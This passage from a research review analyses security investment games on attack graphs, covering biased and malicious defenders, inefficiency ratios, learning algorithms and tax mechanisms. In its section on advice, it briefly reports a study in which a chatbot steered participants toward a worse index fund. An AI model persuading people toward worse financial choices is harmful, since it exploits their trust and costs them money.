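Rational defenders can also have many equilibria. Suppose one edge leads from the source to defender 1's asset and a second leads from there to defender 2's asset, and each defender has 2 units to invest. A rational defender 2 is equally safe whichever edge the money goes on, but defender 1 benefits only from money on the first edge. Defender 1's vulnerability can therefore be anywhere from 0.14, with none of defender 2's money on that edge, to 0.02, with all of it. A biased defender 2 thinks that two equally protected edges are safest. Since defender 1 puts 2 units on the first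 edge, the biased defender 2 puts everything on the second, which removes every equilibrium in which defender 1 gets help.

### When bias protects someone else

Bias can also have the opposite effect. In another example from Abdallah and colleagues, two routes of two edges each lead from the source to defender 1's asset, and a single edge leads from that asset to defender 2's. Each defender loses 200 if their asset is compromised. Defender 1 is rational and has a budget of 5, while defender 2 has a budget of 20.

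If defender 2 is also rational, it puts all 20 units on the last edge, because every attack on its asset must cross that edge. Defender 1 gets no help and can put only 2.5 units on each route, so its expected loss is 200 × exp(−2.5), or 16.42. Defender 2's expected loss is close to zero.

If defender 2 has an *α* of 0.6, the last edge gets only 14.64 units and each of the four earlier edges gets 1.34. Each route to defender 1's asset now has 5.18 units, and the total expected loss falls to 1.13. Defender 2's expected loss rises about fifteenfold but is still less than a millionth of one unit of money. Defender 2 had so much money on the last edge that moving some of it greatly reduced defender 1's expected loss while barely raising its own.

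### How far this depends on the budgets and the bias

The bias has to be fairly strong to have this effect. As in the earlier graph with two branches, defender 2 wants the last edge to have 2^(1/(1 − *α*)) times as much money as each earlier edge. This ratio is 5.7 when *α* is 0.6 and 32 when *α* is 0.8. Defender 1 has already put 1.25 units on each earlier edge, so a defender 2 with an *α* of 0.75 or more would add nothing to those edges, and the total loss would stay at 16.42. In the experiment with 91 students, only the lowest fifth had a measured *α* below 0.64.

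The size of the benefit also depends on how unequal the budgets are. The table shows the total expected loss at equilibrium, with the total budget fixed at 25 and defender 2's *α* fixed at 0.6.

| Budgets of defenders 1 and 2 | Both rational | Defender 2 biased, defender 1 spends evenly on four edges | Defender 2 biased, defender 1 spends only on the two entry edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 20 | 16.42 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
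| 10 and 15 | 1.35 | 1.13 | 0.19 |
| 12.5 and 12.5 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.08 |

If defender 1 spends evenly, the benefit shrinks quickly as the budgets become more equal, and it disappears once defender 2 has less than about 1.4 times defender 1's budget. Two rational defenders with equal budgets do better than the unequal pair with a biased defender 2 (0.39 against 1.13). In this example, bias offsets part of the harm from a bad division of money.

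The last column shows that defender 1 can take advantage of the bias. Given what defender 2 has spent, defender 1 is equally safe whether it spends on all four edges or only on the two that leave the source. But a biased defender tends to spend on empty edges, so if defender 1 leaves the two inner edges empty, defender 2 will pay to protect them, even when the budgets are equal.

### How far it depends on who owns what

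Turning the graph round reverses the effect. Suppose a single edge leads from the source to defender 1's asset, and two separate two-edge routes lead from that asset to defender 2's. Defender 1 has a budget of 1 unit and defender 2 has 4, so the budgets are as unequal as before but small enough to leave noticeable risks.

A rational defender 2 spends its whole budget on the first edge, because that edge is the min-cut. This also protects defender 1, and each defender has an expected loss of 1.35. If defender 2 has an *α* of 0.6, it spends about half of its budget on the four later edges, which does not protect defender 1. Defender 1's expected loss rises to 10.7 and defender 2's to 3.8. With the same budgets on the original graph, defender 2's bias would lower the total expected loss from 124 to 75.

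A biased defender therefore helps others when it moves money onto edges they depend on, and harms them when it moves money off those edges. An organisation has reason to worry about a neighbour's bias if its systems lie behind a shared entry point, but may benefit from that bias if its systems lie on the way to a richer neighbour's systems.

### Simulations of energy and control systems

In *BASCPS*, Abdallah and colleagues compared individual defence, in which each defender may spend only on their own part of the system, with joint defence, in which they may spend anywhere. They tested a local energy system in which one defender protects a solar generator and the other an electric vehicle charging station. When one defender had 20% of the total budget, joint defence cut the total loss by 88.5% if both were rational, and by 81.2% if both had an *α* of 0.6.

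Rational defenders gained at least as much from joint defence as biased ones, so bias can't be the main reason it helped. In this system both defenders lose money if either piece of equipment fails, so the richer one has a selfish reason to protect the poorer one. Hota and colleagues had already found in their simulations of the two utilities that a richer rational defender can gain by protecting a poorer one's assets.

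Letting defenders spend anywhere sometimes reduced total loss more than removing their bias did. In the energy system, when the budget split was 40:60 or more unequal, two biased defenders under joint defence had a lower total loss than two rational defenders under individual defence.

The simulations in *MORSHED* show that unequal budgets can also make bias more harmful. When Abdallah and colleagues lowered the *α* of both utilities from 1 to 0.4 under individual defence, the total loss rose by 6% with equal budgets, but by 25% when one utility had a fifth of the money. They explain that the poorer defender wastes some of a small budget on edges that matter little, while the richer one also spends badly. Under individual defence each utility has to spend within its own subnetwork, so the richer one's misplaced money cannot reach the poorer one's edges as it did in the example with budgets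 of 5 and 20.

Bias also increases losses more when the defenders' systems are more connected. In the energy system, increasing the links between the two sides from 2 to 12 raised the total loss by 500% for rational defenders and by 1,230% for defenders with an *α* of 0.6. Abdallah and colleagues attribute the difference to money that biased defenders put on the crossing edges instead of the critical ones. They calculated these losses at the equilibrium that best-response dynamics reached, so another starting point might have given different figures.

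## How inefficient the equilibria are

A planner who pooled the defenders' budgets and knew the true probabilities could never do worse than the defenders do at an equilibrium, and could often do much better. Abdallah and colleagues measure the gap with a ratio that they call the Price of Behavioral Anarchy:

total true cost at the worst Nash equilibrium ÷ total true cost at the social optimum

A ratio of 1 means that the defenders lose nothing by acting separately. If every defender has an *α* of 1, the ratio is the ordinary price of anarchy, which Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou introduced in 1999 to measure how much a system loses when its users act selfishly. Both costs are calculated with the true probabilities, because perceived costs would favour the plans that biased defenders choose.

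When a game has several equilibria, the Price of Behavioral Anarchy uses the worst one. In the previous section's example with two biased defenders, a planner would put 14 units on each of the two edges that leave the source. The equilibrium that defender 1 prefers costs 35 times as much as the planner's solution, and the one that defender 2 prefers costs about 205 times as much. The Price of Behavioral Anarchy in that game is therefore at least 205, even though the defenders might never reach the worse equilibrium.

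### An upper limit

Abdallah and colleagues proved that the ratio can never exceed exp(*B*), where *B* is the defenders' total budget. Suppose that nobody spends anything, and that the attacker's best path to asset *m* then succeeds with probability *P*ₘ. Spending can only lower probabilities, so the total true cost at any equilibrium is at most

Σₘ *L*ₘ*P*ₘ

Even if the planner put all *B* units on the attacker's best path to *m*, that path would still succeed with probability *P*ₘ exp(−*B*). The social optimum therefore costs at least exp(−*B*) times the sum above, so the equilibrium cost is at most exp(*B*) times the optimal cost.

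The proof does not depend on how the defenders make decisions, so the limit would also hold for defenders who spent at random. The limit compares a system with no protection to one in which every unit of the budget protects every asset at once. It rises from 20 for a budget of 3 to 403 for a budget of 6 and 72 billion for a budget of 25.

### A chain that almost reaches the limit

Abdallah and colleagues used a chain of *K* defenders to show that no smaller limit holds for every graph. A single path runs from the source through defender 1's asset, then defender 2's, and so on. All baselines are 1, and each defender has an equal share of the budget, *B*/*K*. Defender 1's asset is worth *K*, and the other assets are worth 1 in total.

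A planner would spend everything on the first edge, because every attack has to cross it. The total cost would then be (*K* + 1) exp(−*B*). But there is an equilibrium in which each defender spends only on the edge that leads into their own asset. The first edge then gets just *B*/*K*, and defender 1's expected loss alone is *K* exp(−*B*/*K*). The ratio is therefore at least

*K*/(*K* + 1) × exp(*B* − *B*/*K*)

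which approaches exp(*B*) as the number of defenders grows.

With a total budget of 3 split among ten defenders, defender 1 has 0.3 units to spend, and an attack on the most valuable asset succeeds 74% of the time. Defender 1's expected loss alone is 7.41, while the planner's allocation gives all ten defenders a combined expected loss of 0.55. The ratio of total loss at equilibrium to total loss under the planner is therefore at least 13.5. It is at least 19.3 with 100 defenders, and this lower bound approaches 20.1 as the number of defenders grows.

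Most of this inefficiency comes from how the budget is divided among the defenders. With ten defenders, defender 1 owns ten elevenths of the value but has a tenth of the budget. Given the whole budget, defender 1 would spend it all on the first edge, and the ratio would be 1.

The worst case is just as bad when defenders judge probabilities correctly. A rational defender near the end of the chain is equally safe whichever edge on the path to their asset they invest in, so they have no reason to move money away from the last edge on that path. The same investments are therefore an equilibrium when everyone is rational, and the ordinary price of anarchy is as high as the Price of Behavioral Anarchy.

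Bias does affect which equilibria are possible. Rational defenders also have an equilibrium in which everyone spends on the first edge, which is the social optimum. Bias removes this equilibrium, because biased defenders prefer to spread protection evenly along a path. If every defender after the first has an *α* below 1, the bad equilibrium is the only one. It is no worse than it was without bias, so a ratio based on the worst equilibrium doesn't measure this effect. The same ratio for the best equilibrium, known as the price of stability, would be 1 for the rational defenders and at least 13.5 for ten biased ones.

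### Separating bias from selfishness

To show what bias adds, the table compares the Price of Behavioral Anarchy with the ordinary price of anarchy for the chain and for three graphs from earlier sections. In the "one-entrance" graph, a single edge leads from the source to defender 1's asset, and two routes lead from there to defender 2's. In the "two-entrance" graph, two routes lead from the source to defender 1's asset, and a single edge leads from there to defender 2's. In both, each asset is worth 200, defender 1 is rational with a budget of 1, and defender 2 has a budget of 4.

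| Graph | *α* of the biased defenders | Ordinary price of anarchy | Price of Behavioral Anarchy | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two branches between shared edges, one defender, budget 6 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.7 | 403 |
| One-entrance | 0.6 | 1 | 5.4 | 148 |
| Two-entrance | 0.6 | 3.8 | 2.3 | 148 |
| Chain of ten, budget 3 | Any | At least 13.5 | At least 13.5 | 20.1 |

In the first two rows, rational defenders would reach the social optimum, so bias causes all of the inefficiency. On the two-entrance graph, the Price of Behavioral Anarchy is lower than the ordinary price of anarchy because the biased defender 2 spends money on edges that also protect defender 1. So a high Price of Behavioral Anarchy is not evidence that bias is harmful, and correcting the bias could raise that price further.

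Bias alone can also push the ratio close to its limit of exp(*B*), but only on graphs very unlike real attack graphs, so the limit is a poor guide to how much bias raises risk in practice. For example, suppose one defender has a budget of 3 and an *α* of 0.5, and every attack crosses one shared edge and then one of ten parallel branches. If each branch has ten edges, the defender spends half the budget on the branches, and the true risk is 3.9 times the lowest possible. With 1,000 edges per branch, the defender spends almost the whole budget on the branches, and the ratio is 14.5.

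### Large ratios and small risks

A ratio can be huge even when both risks it compares are tiny. If the budgets on the two-entrance graph are 5 and 20 instead of 1 and 4, the ordinary price of anarchy is about 11,000 and the Price of Behavioral Anarchy is about 760. But the biased defenders' total expected loss is 1.13, out of assets worth 400, so even a perfect planner could reduce the loss by at most 1.13. On the one-entrance graph with budgets of 1 and 4, the ratio is 5.4, but a planner could reduce the loss by 11.8.

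Ratios this large also depend on the model's very small probabilities being accurate. With a budget of 25, the planner on the two-entrance graph reduces each asset's vulnerability to about 1 in 270,000. A 1% chance that the graph omits a route any intruder could use to reach both assets would add about 4 to the expected loss under every plan and reduce the ratio for the biased defenders from 760 to 1.3. No security team can rule out a 1% chance of a missing route, so the difference in expected loss is usually a better measure of the benefit of coordination.

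### The local energy system

Abdallah and colleagues also computed the ratio for a more realistic case, the local energy system from the previous section, which has a solar generator and a charging station. The case follows DER.1, a failure scenario that the National Electric Sector Cybersecurity Organization Resource, a US programme for the electricity industry, wrote for distributed energy resources such as small generators and batteries. In this scenario, an intruder gains access to the interface staff use to control the equipment and changes the settings so that the equipment keeps supplying power during a fault. This can damage the system or electrocute a repair worker.

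The ratio rose as the defenders' *α* fell and as the total budget grew. A planner uses each extra unit of budget better than the defenders do, so the ratio can keep growing while both risks shrink, as it did in the graph with two branches.

Abdallah and colleagues caution that inefficiency does not increase with the budget on every network. The simplest exception is a single defender protecting a target at the end of a chain of edges, where bias does no harm and the ratio is 1 for every budget. The effect can also depend on who receives the extra money. When both defenders on the two-entrance graph are rational, a larger budget for defender 2 raises the price of anarchy, but a larger budget for defender 1 does not change it, because defender 1 spends the extra money as a planner would.

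In *BASCPS*, Abdallah and colleagues found that bias does the most harm with moderate budgets. This can be consistent with a ratio that keeps rising if harm means the extra expected loss. In the graph with two branches, a biased defender with a target worth 1 has an expected loss of exp(−5*B*/6), compared with exp(−*B*) for a rational one. The table shows how the ratio and the extra loss change with the budget.

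| Budget | Biased defender's expected loss | Rational defender's expected loss | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.920 | 0.905 | 0.015 | 1.02 |
| 1.1 | 0.400 | 0.333 | 0.067 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 0.0067 | 0.0025 | 0.0043 | 2.7 |
| 12 | 0.000045 | 0.000006 | 0.000039 | 7.4 |

A defender with almost no money has little to misallocate, and one with a lot of money faces little risk even with a poor plan. The difference is largest at a budget of about 1.1, where the ratio is still close to 1.

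### Defenders who want the system to fail

All the defenders so far have tried to limit their own losses. *Selfish or Malicious* (Abdallah, Woods and Cason, 2026) adds defenders who try to make the total cost as high as possible. Such a defender could be a supplier controlled by a hostile government or a manager bribed by an attacker.

They show that the game still has an equilibrium. Rosen's theorem, which guarantees one for selfish defenders, doesn't carry over directly, because it requires each player to minimise a convex cost and a malicious defender maximises one. But if investment can only make edges harder to cross, and nobody has to invest, then investing nothing is a best response for a malicious defender, whatever the others do. The remaining defenders then play an ordinary security game among themselves, which has a pure Nash equilibrium.

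To measure the damage, Abdallah and colleagues adapt measures from research on malicious players. *The Price of Malice*, by Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer, defines the price of malice as the efficiency a system loses compared with one in which everyone is merely selfish. Their example is a network in which each computer's owner decides whether to install antivirus software. A virus then starts at a random computer and spreads to every unprotected neighbour.

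The two graphs from the earlier table show how much the price of malice depends on the system. The budgets are again 1 and 4, and defender 1 is rational. The table gives the total expected loss, with defender 1's share in brackets.

| Defender 2 | Two-entrance graph | One-entrance graph |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | 124 (121) | 2.7 (1.3) |
| Biased, *α* = 0.6 | 75 (71) | 14.5 (10.7) |
| Malicious | 243 (121) | 147 (74) |

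On the two-entrance graph, defender 1 is no worse off with a malicious neighbour than with a rational selfish one, because neither kind of neighbour spends anything on the routes to defender 1's asset. The price of malice is about 2 there, and the total cost doubles only because the malicious defender leaves their own asset exposed. On the one-entrance graph the price of malice is 55, because a selfish defender 2 would have protected the entrance that both defenders rely on. The price of malice is therefore highest where selfish defenders would have protected one another unintentionally.

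The result also depends on which defender the malicious one replaces. On the one-entrance graph, replacing a biased defender 2 with a malicious one multiplies the total loss by 10 instead of 55, because the biased defender was already protecting the entrance badly. On the two-entrance graph, using the biased defender as the baseline raises the factor from 2 to 3.2.

Researchers have defined the price of malice in several ways, which can give different values. In *Malicious Bayesian Congestion Games* (2008), which studies traffic on shared resources, each player is malicious with some probability, and the social cost covers only the selfish players. If the defenders' losses were counted in the same way, the price of malice on the two-entrance graph would fall from 2 to 1. The paper also uses a "Price of Byzantine Anarchy", which compares the worst equilibrium with malicious players to the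 social optimum. *The Effect of Malice on the Social Optimum in Linear Load Balancing* (2009) measures how malicious players change the optimum, and calls this the "cost of malice" to avoid giving "price of malice" a third definition.

Moscibroda and colleagues found that malicious players can even improve overall welfare in the antivirus game if the selfish players are very risk-averse, because fear of an unprotected neighbour gives them a reason to install the software. Defenders with fixed budgets can't respond to fear by spending more, so a malicious defender could improve the overall outcome only by causing the others to allocate their money better.

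Abdallah, Woods and Cason derive bounds on the inefficiency and show that it grows exponentially with the security budget. The one-entrance graph helps explain why. In it, the price of malice relative to a rational defender 2 is exp(*B*₂), where *B*₂ is defender 2's budget. Doubling that budget from 4 to 8 would raise the price from 55 to almost 3,000. The expected loss with a malicious defender would stay at 147, because that defender wastes the money either way. The price would rise only because the loss that an honest defender could have achieved would fall from 2.7 to 0.05.

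The earlier limit of exp(*B*) on the ratio to the social optimum also applies to malicious defenders who can only waste money, because its proof doesn't depend on anyone's motives. A real insider could do more harm, for example by giving an intruder a password. If that raised an edge's success probability above its baseline, the system could end up worse than if nobody had spent anything, and the ratio could exceed the limit. On a path with a baseline probability of 0.1, an insider who made every step certain to succeed would make an attack ten times as likely to succeed as before anyone invested.

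Abdallah, Woods and Cason evaluated their models on four real-world interdependent systems, comparing equilibrium investments with socially optimal ones. They also compared their approach with four popular methods for allocating security resources on attack graphs. No such method can do better than the social optimum with the same budget and cost function, but a central planner who applied one to the pooled budget could do better than an equilibrium. On the chain of ten defenders, even splitting the pooled budget equally between the first two edges would lower defender 1's expected loss from 7.41 to 2.23. The planner would need authority over all ten budgets, and a malicious defender would have no reason to hand theirs over.

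## Correcting bias with computed advice and repeated play

Even if nobody has authority over every budget, a single defender can improve their own plan by having a computer calculate it with the true probabilities. Morshed, a method that Abdallah and colleagues proposed in 2020, combines this idea with algorithms that learn from repeated attacks. In simulations it reduced losses by factors of up to 18.66, but the largest reductions were for a defender assumed to be very biased, and some of the learning took hundreds of rounds.

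### A minimum spend on every edge

Defenders in this model have two biases. They misjudge the probability on each edge, as before, and they also spread their money. Defender *k* puts at least a fixed amount *η*ₖ on every edge they are allowed to protect:

*x* ≥ *η*ₖ

This minimum represents the naive diversification that the researchers saw in their student experiment. Setting *η*ₖ to 0 leaves only the misjudged probabilities.

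Suppose a defender of the earlier graph, which has two branches between shared edges, has a budget of 6 and a minimum of 0.5 per edge. If the defender judges probabilities correctly, they have to put 0.5 on each of the six edges and can add the other 3 units to the shared ones. Every path then has 5 units on it, for a true risk of 0.0067, the same as for a defender with an *α* of 0.5 and no minimum. The remedy is also the same, so an adviser can suggest a better plan without finding out which bias a defender has.

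### What one computed plan gains

For a single round, Morshed solves the convex programme described earlier with *α* set to 1 and no minimum. Abdallah and colleagues tested Morshed on five systems. Two appeared earlier: the industrial control system with two utilities, which they call SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), and the local energy system from the DER.1 failure scenario. They tested SCADA with only external attackers and also with attacks from inside.

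In the e-commerce system, an attacker starts on the internet and tries to reach a database of customers' card details. A firewall separates the public web server from two internal servers. In the internet telephony system, the attacker can at first reach only a mail server and a name server, and wants to eavesdrop on calls. The fifth system is the IEEE 300-bus network, a standard test model of a power grid. A bus is a point where lines, generators and consumers connect. Three defenders each own one region and protect the buses that have generators.

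| System | Maximum gain | Average gain | Nodes | Edges | Critical assets | Min-cut edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet telephony | 18.66 | 4.46 | 20 | 28 | 4 | 2 |
| E-commerce | 18.28 | 3.70 | 18 | 26 | 4 | 1 |
| IEEE 300-bus grid | 11.25 | 5.85 | 300 | 822 | 69 | 98 |
| SCADA, internal attacks | 9.42 | 4.43 | 13 | 26 | 6 | 8 |
| SCADA, external attacks | 2.63 | 1.43 | 13 | 20 | 6 | 2 |
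| DER.1 | 2.38 | 1.29 | 22 | 32 | 2 | 2 |

The maximum gain is the total loss with an *α* of 0.4 divided by the total loss with an *α* of 1. Few people are likely to have a bias as strong as an *α* of 0.4, judging by the values measured in the experiment with 91 students. The ratio depends heavily on the *α* chosen. On the graph with two branches and a budget of 6, it is 3.2 for an *α* of 0.4 but only 1.2 for an *α* of 0.8.

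The average gain assumes that half of the decision-makers are rational and the other half have an *α* between 0.4 and 1. On the power grid, the average gain was 5.85, so the biased half lost 10.7 times as much as rational defenders, which is close to the maximum of 11.25. Either most of these simulated defenders had an *α* near 0.4, or even a mild bias greatly increased losses on that graph.

For a single defender, the gain can never be less than 1, because the rational plan is by definition the one with the lowest true loss. The simulations can therefore show how much a computed plan would help a defender who behaves as the model assumes, but not whether real defenders behave that way. With several defenders, the gain can be less than 1. In the earlier two-entrance example, correcting defender 2's bias would raise the total expected loss from 75 to 124.

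The power grid's attack graph is the map of physical connections between buses, but an intruder who controls one substation can't travel down a power line to the next. A real attack would follow the communication links and shared software, which may form a very different graph.

On these systems, the min-cut approach of Sheyner and colleagues produced the same plan as the rational one. A manager could have got the same protection in a single round by finding the smallest set of edges that blocks every path. That method is also much easier to explain to a board than a convex programme.

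### Learning the attacker's paths

The first learning algorithm drops the assumption that the attacker takes the best path. It looks at the last *N* rounds and gives each path a weight *β* equal to the share of those rounds in which the attacker used it. The defender then minimises

*C* = Σₘ *L*ₘ × Σ (*β* × the product of *w*(*p*) along the path)

where the inner sum covers all paths to asset *m*. The defender has to observe which path each attack took, for instance through an intrusion detection system. The computer also has to list every path, which becomes impractical on graphs like the earlier chain of diamonds, with its million paths.

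Abdallah and colleagues define four kinds of attacker to test the learning. A replay attacker repeats the same path to each asset in every round, and a random attacker chooses each path with equal probability. An adaptive attacker takes the path it has used least in the last *N* rounds. A "minmax" attacker always takes the path with the highest chance of success, as in the basic model.

Learning helps most against the replay attacker. In the simulations, a biased defender who learned the paths became as safe as a rational one after about 40 rounds. The graph with two branches shows why. Once the defender sees that the attacker uses only one path, they divide all 6 units evenly along it, which is as good as any other split along a single path. The risk falls from 0.0067 to 0.0025. But the other branch now has no investment, so an attacker who switched to it would face only the 3 units on the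 shared edges and succeed with probability 0.05.

Against a random attacker on the same graph, both branches get about the same weight. The biased defender goes back to spending 2 on each shared edge and 0.5 on each branch edge, so learning does not reduce the harm from the bias.

The adaptive attacker can exploit the defender's learning. Suppose there are two equal routes, a budget of 4 and a memory of three rounds, and the attacker has used the first route twice and the second once. A rational defender who relies on these frequencies spends 2.35 on the first route and 1.65 on the second. The attacker then takes the less used second route and succeeds with probability 0.19. If the defender had ignored the history and spent 2 on each route, the probability would have been 0.14.

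The table gives the probability of a successful attack when the defender is rational. The first column of figures covers a single round against an attacker who takes the best path, and the others cover repeated rounds with learning.

| System | Best path, no learning | Replay | Random | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCADA | 0.035 | 0.010 | 0.029 | 0.035 |
| DER.1 | 0.075 | 0.037 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
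| E-commerce | 0.124 | 0.007 | 0.097 | 0.097 |
| Internet telephony | 0.337 | 0.084 | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| IEEE 300-bus grid | 0.431 | 0.086 | 0.168 | 0.186 |

Learning helps least against the adaptive attacker. This attacker does as well as the random attacker on three systems and better on the other two, and on SCADA learning gives no benefit against it.

The columns are only roughly comparable. For a fixed defence-in-depth plan on SCADA, the same set of results gives a probability of 0.110 against an attacker who takes the best path and 0.582 against a random one. A random attacker can't do better than the best-path attacker against the same defence, so the two figures must measure different things.

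In practice, an intrusion detection system also misses some attacks. If it monitors one route closely and another hardly at all, most of the attacks it records will be on the first route. The algorithm would then move money away from the route where intruders go unnoticed.

### Learning to be less biased

The second algorithm leaves the attacker on the best path and tries to raise the defender's *α*. Abdallah sets it out in full in the thesis. It starts with a list of possible values of *α* and gives each one a score, called a propensity. In each round, the defender:

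1. draws a value of *α* at random, with probabilities proportional to the propensities;
2. invests in the way that looks best to someone with that *α*;
3. receives a reward equal to the loss with no protection at all minus the true expected loss under this investment;
4. adds the reward to the propensity of the *α* that was drawn.

Values of *α* that lead to lower true losses earn larger rewards, so the defender should come to use them more often. In simulations starting from an *α* of 0.2, the probability of investing rationally passed 0.9 after 100 rounds and approached 1 by round 500 on four of the five systems. Learning was slower on the telephone system, which has more edges crossing between routes. When the researchers varied the starting propensities, the probability took about 400 rounds on average to pass 0.95.

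This convergence depends on the biased plans earning much smaller rewards than the rational plan. On the graph with two branches, where the target is worth 1, the rational plan earns 0.9975 and the plan for an *α* of 0.5 earns 0.9933. Suppose these are the only two options and both start with a propensity of 0.1. The plan the defender draws first then has a 92% chance of being drawn again, so a defender who starts with the biased plan is likely to keep choosing it.

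Abdallah's convergence result doesn't rule this out. When the starting propensities are equal, it requires the ratio of the rational reward to the biased reward to be much larger than the ratio of biased rounds to rational rounds. If the rewards are almost equal, this means assuming that the defender has already chosen the rational plan far more often than the biased one.

A more basic difficulty is that the reward uses each plan's true expected loss, which the defender can't calculate without the true probabilities. If these were known, a computer could find the best plan immediately, without 400 rounds of trial and error. Otherwise, the defender sees only whether an attack got through. With one attack a month on this graph, a defender would wait about 12 years on average for the first breach under the biased plan and 34 under the rational one.

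The third algorithm is a hybrid. The defender draws an *α* as in the second algorithm, but then minimises the path-weighted cost from the first, so the defender needs both kinds of information. Over 500 rounds, the hybrid reduced losses against all four attackers, especially the replay and minmax attackers. Losses still jumped in rounds when the defender drew a low *α*, though this happened less often as learning went on. The hybrid had the largest average gain on all five systems.

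### From simulated rounds to real budgets

A company that sets its security budget once a year would take 100 years to complete 100 rounds. If it changed the budget monthly, 500 rounds would still take more than 40 years, and by then the network and its attackers would have changed many times. Woods and colleagues add that investigators often don't reveal how a breach happened until months or years later, so the company may make several more decisions before it gets the feedback.

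People can also fail to learn from plentiful feedback. In *Security under Uncertainty*, Moisan and Gonzalez (2017) had 927 people play 100 rounds of a simple game. In each round, the player chose whether to watch a network and a computerised attacker chose whether to hack it. Players began with 200 points. Against an attacker that chose at random, the best strategy was to watch in every round, which would have left them with 250 points on average. They watched 82% of the time and finished with 156.

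The shortfall was larger against an adaptive attacker, which responded to the defender's past choices. A player who understood the attacker's rule could have finished with 395.5 points, but the average was 132. Players averaged 163 points when they knew every payoff exactly, but only 107 when a watched attack might succeed with a probability they weren't told, which is the situation a real defender faces.

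The computed plan depends on estimates too. Abdallah and colleagues derived their baselines, such as 0.78 for control software and 0.9 for remote authentication, from ratings of published software flaws. These ratings measure how easy a flaw is to exploit, not how often attacks on it succeed.

To check that the results didn't depend on these figures, they drew random baselines for every edge of SCADA 1,000 times, and rational spending still reduced the loss by a factor of 1.53 on average. Their conclusion that the gain exists for any combination of baselines is too strong, because on the graph with two branches the bias does no harm when every baseline is 0.3. The test also assumes that the adviser knows each new set of baselines. In the earlier example of two routes, mistaking a baseline of one third for 1 raised the risk by a factor of 1.7, more than the average gain on DER.1 or on SCADA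 with external attacks.

### Whether people take the advice

Woods and colleagues noted in 2021 that human managers still made most decisions about protecting infrastructure, partly because old components make automation difficult. They cited Logg and colleagues (2019) as evidence that security experts ignore algorithmic advice even when it is more accurate than their own judgement.

Some people readily follow a computer's advice. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of correct choices by more than 20 percentage points, but one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. Paid human advisers had less influence. A security manager who trusted a computed plan this much would follow it even if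 the attack graph used to compute it was missing an edge.

*Similarity and Consistency in Algorithm-Guided Exploration*, an online experiment on advice from a learning algorithm, found that people were more likely to follow recommendations that stayed consistent over time. Morshed's learning algorithms can recommend a different allocation in every round, so their advice is unlikely to persuade a sceptical manager.

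The closest test on an attack graph is the 2026 experiment by Aref and colleagues, in which forecasts of the attacker's behaviour did not reliably improve protection. Participants who saw the forecasts finished faster, in a median of 255 seconds compared with 342 for the others, and seemed to follow the attacker's choices more closely. They may have used the forecasts to think more efficiently, or they may have stopped thinking for themselves. Aref and colleagues suggest testing this by showing some wrong forecasts, which would mislead only people who had stopped thinking. The display never recommended a node to defend, so the result is weak evidence about advice as direct as Morshed's.

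Experience alone doesn't seem to remove the need for help. *The best laid plans or lack thereof* (2021) analysed 208 sessions of a tabletop security game with 948 players and found that no group of experts made significantly better decisions than anyone else. Jalali's *Decision-Making and Biases in Cybersecurity Capability Development* (2017) compared experienced professionals with beginners over 1,479 runs of a simulation in which security investments took time to pay off. The professionals understood the delays no better than the beginners did, but they learned more from repeated play. A conference version of the study, *Decision Making and Biases in Cybersecurity Capability Development*, reports that both groups made similar errors about uncertain incidents, and calls for training.

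None of these experiments gave people a computed allocation for an attack graph. Researchers could test such advice directly by showing half of the participants the best allocation for the Red network, then giving everyone a new graph without advice. The first stage would measure whether people follow the recommended allocation, and the second whether seeing it had taught them to look for the edges that every attack must cross.

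## Taxes and payments that induce better investment

A computed plan can correct a defender's misjudged probabilities, but it gives the defender no reason to spend money for someone else's benefit. The earlier two-entrance graph shows this problem, with two routes leading to defender 1's asset and a single last edge leading from there to defender 2's. Each asset is worth 200, and the defenders have budgets of 1 and 4 respectively.

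When both defenders are rational, defender 2 protects only the last edge, and the expected losses are 121.3 for defender 1 and 2.2 for defender 2. A planner would put 2.5 units on each route, which would lower the total expected loss from 123.5 to 32.8. But defender 2's expected loss would rise to 16.4, so defender 2 would reject the planner's advice even if it understood it.

Abdallah, Woods and colleagues (2022), in *TASHAROK*, a paper presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, propose that a central regulator change these incentives with money. The regulator could be a government agency or an insurer. It charges each defender *k* a tax *t*ₖ, which is a payment to the defender if it is negative, and the defender then minimises

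*C*ₖ(*x*) + *t*ₖ

where *C*ₖ(*x*) is the expected loss under the investments *x*. The taxes come from a separate pool of money, so they do not reduce anyone's security budget. Abdallah and colleagues adapt two kinds of tax from economics.

### Charging defenders for their effect on others

The first is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism. Each defender reports their possible losses, the regulator computes the best plan for the whole system, and defender *k*'s tax is

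*t*ₖ = Σ *C*ⱼ(*x*) − Σ *C*ⱼ(*x*₋ₖ)

where both sums cover all the other defenders, and *x*₋ₖ is the best plan for them if defender *k* spends nothing. A defender who makes the others safer receives the value of that improvement, and one who makes them less safe pays for the harm.

Defender *k* can't influence the second sum. The first sum plus the defender's own expected loss equals the system's total expected loss. Each defender therefore wants to minimise the same total as the planner.

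In the example, the lowest expected loss defender 1 could achieve alone is 121.3, and the planner's plan lowers this to 16.4. Defender 2 therefore receives 104.9 for following the plan, and would receive nothing if it put all 4 units on the last edge. Defender 1 pays 12.8 because the plan uses defender 2's budget to protect defender 1, which raises defender 2's expected loss from 3.7 to 16.4.

### Charging defenders for the protection they receive

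The second is the Externality mechanism, which charges each defender for the benefit they get from everyone's spending:

*t*ₖ = −Σ *x* × ∂*C*ₖ/∂*x*

The sum covers every defender's spending on every edge. The derivative ∂*C*ₖ/∂*x* is the rate at which a little more of that spending changes defender *k*'s expected loss, measured at the social optimum. (The formula in *TASHAROK* multiplies by the defender's loss a second time, but the worked example in its appendix does not.)

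At the planner's solution in the example, an extra unit divided evenly between the two routes would lower either defender's expected loss at a rate of 8.2. Each defender therefore pays 8.2 per unit, or 41.0 for all 5 units. At that price, defender 1 wants exactly 5 units on the routes, because a smaller amount would save less in tax than it would add in expected loss. Defender 2 is indifferent between the planner's plan and some others, but only the planner's plan suits both defenders.

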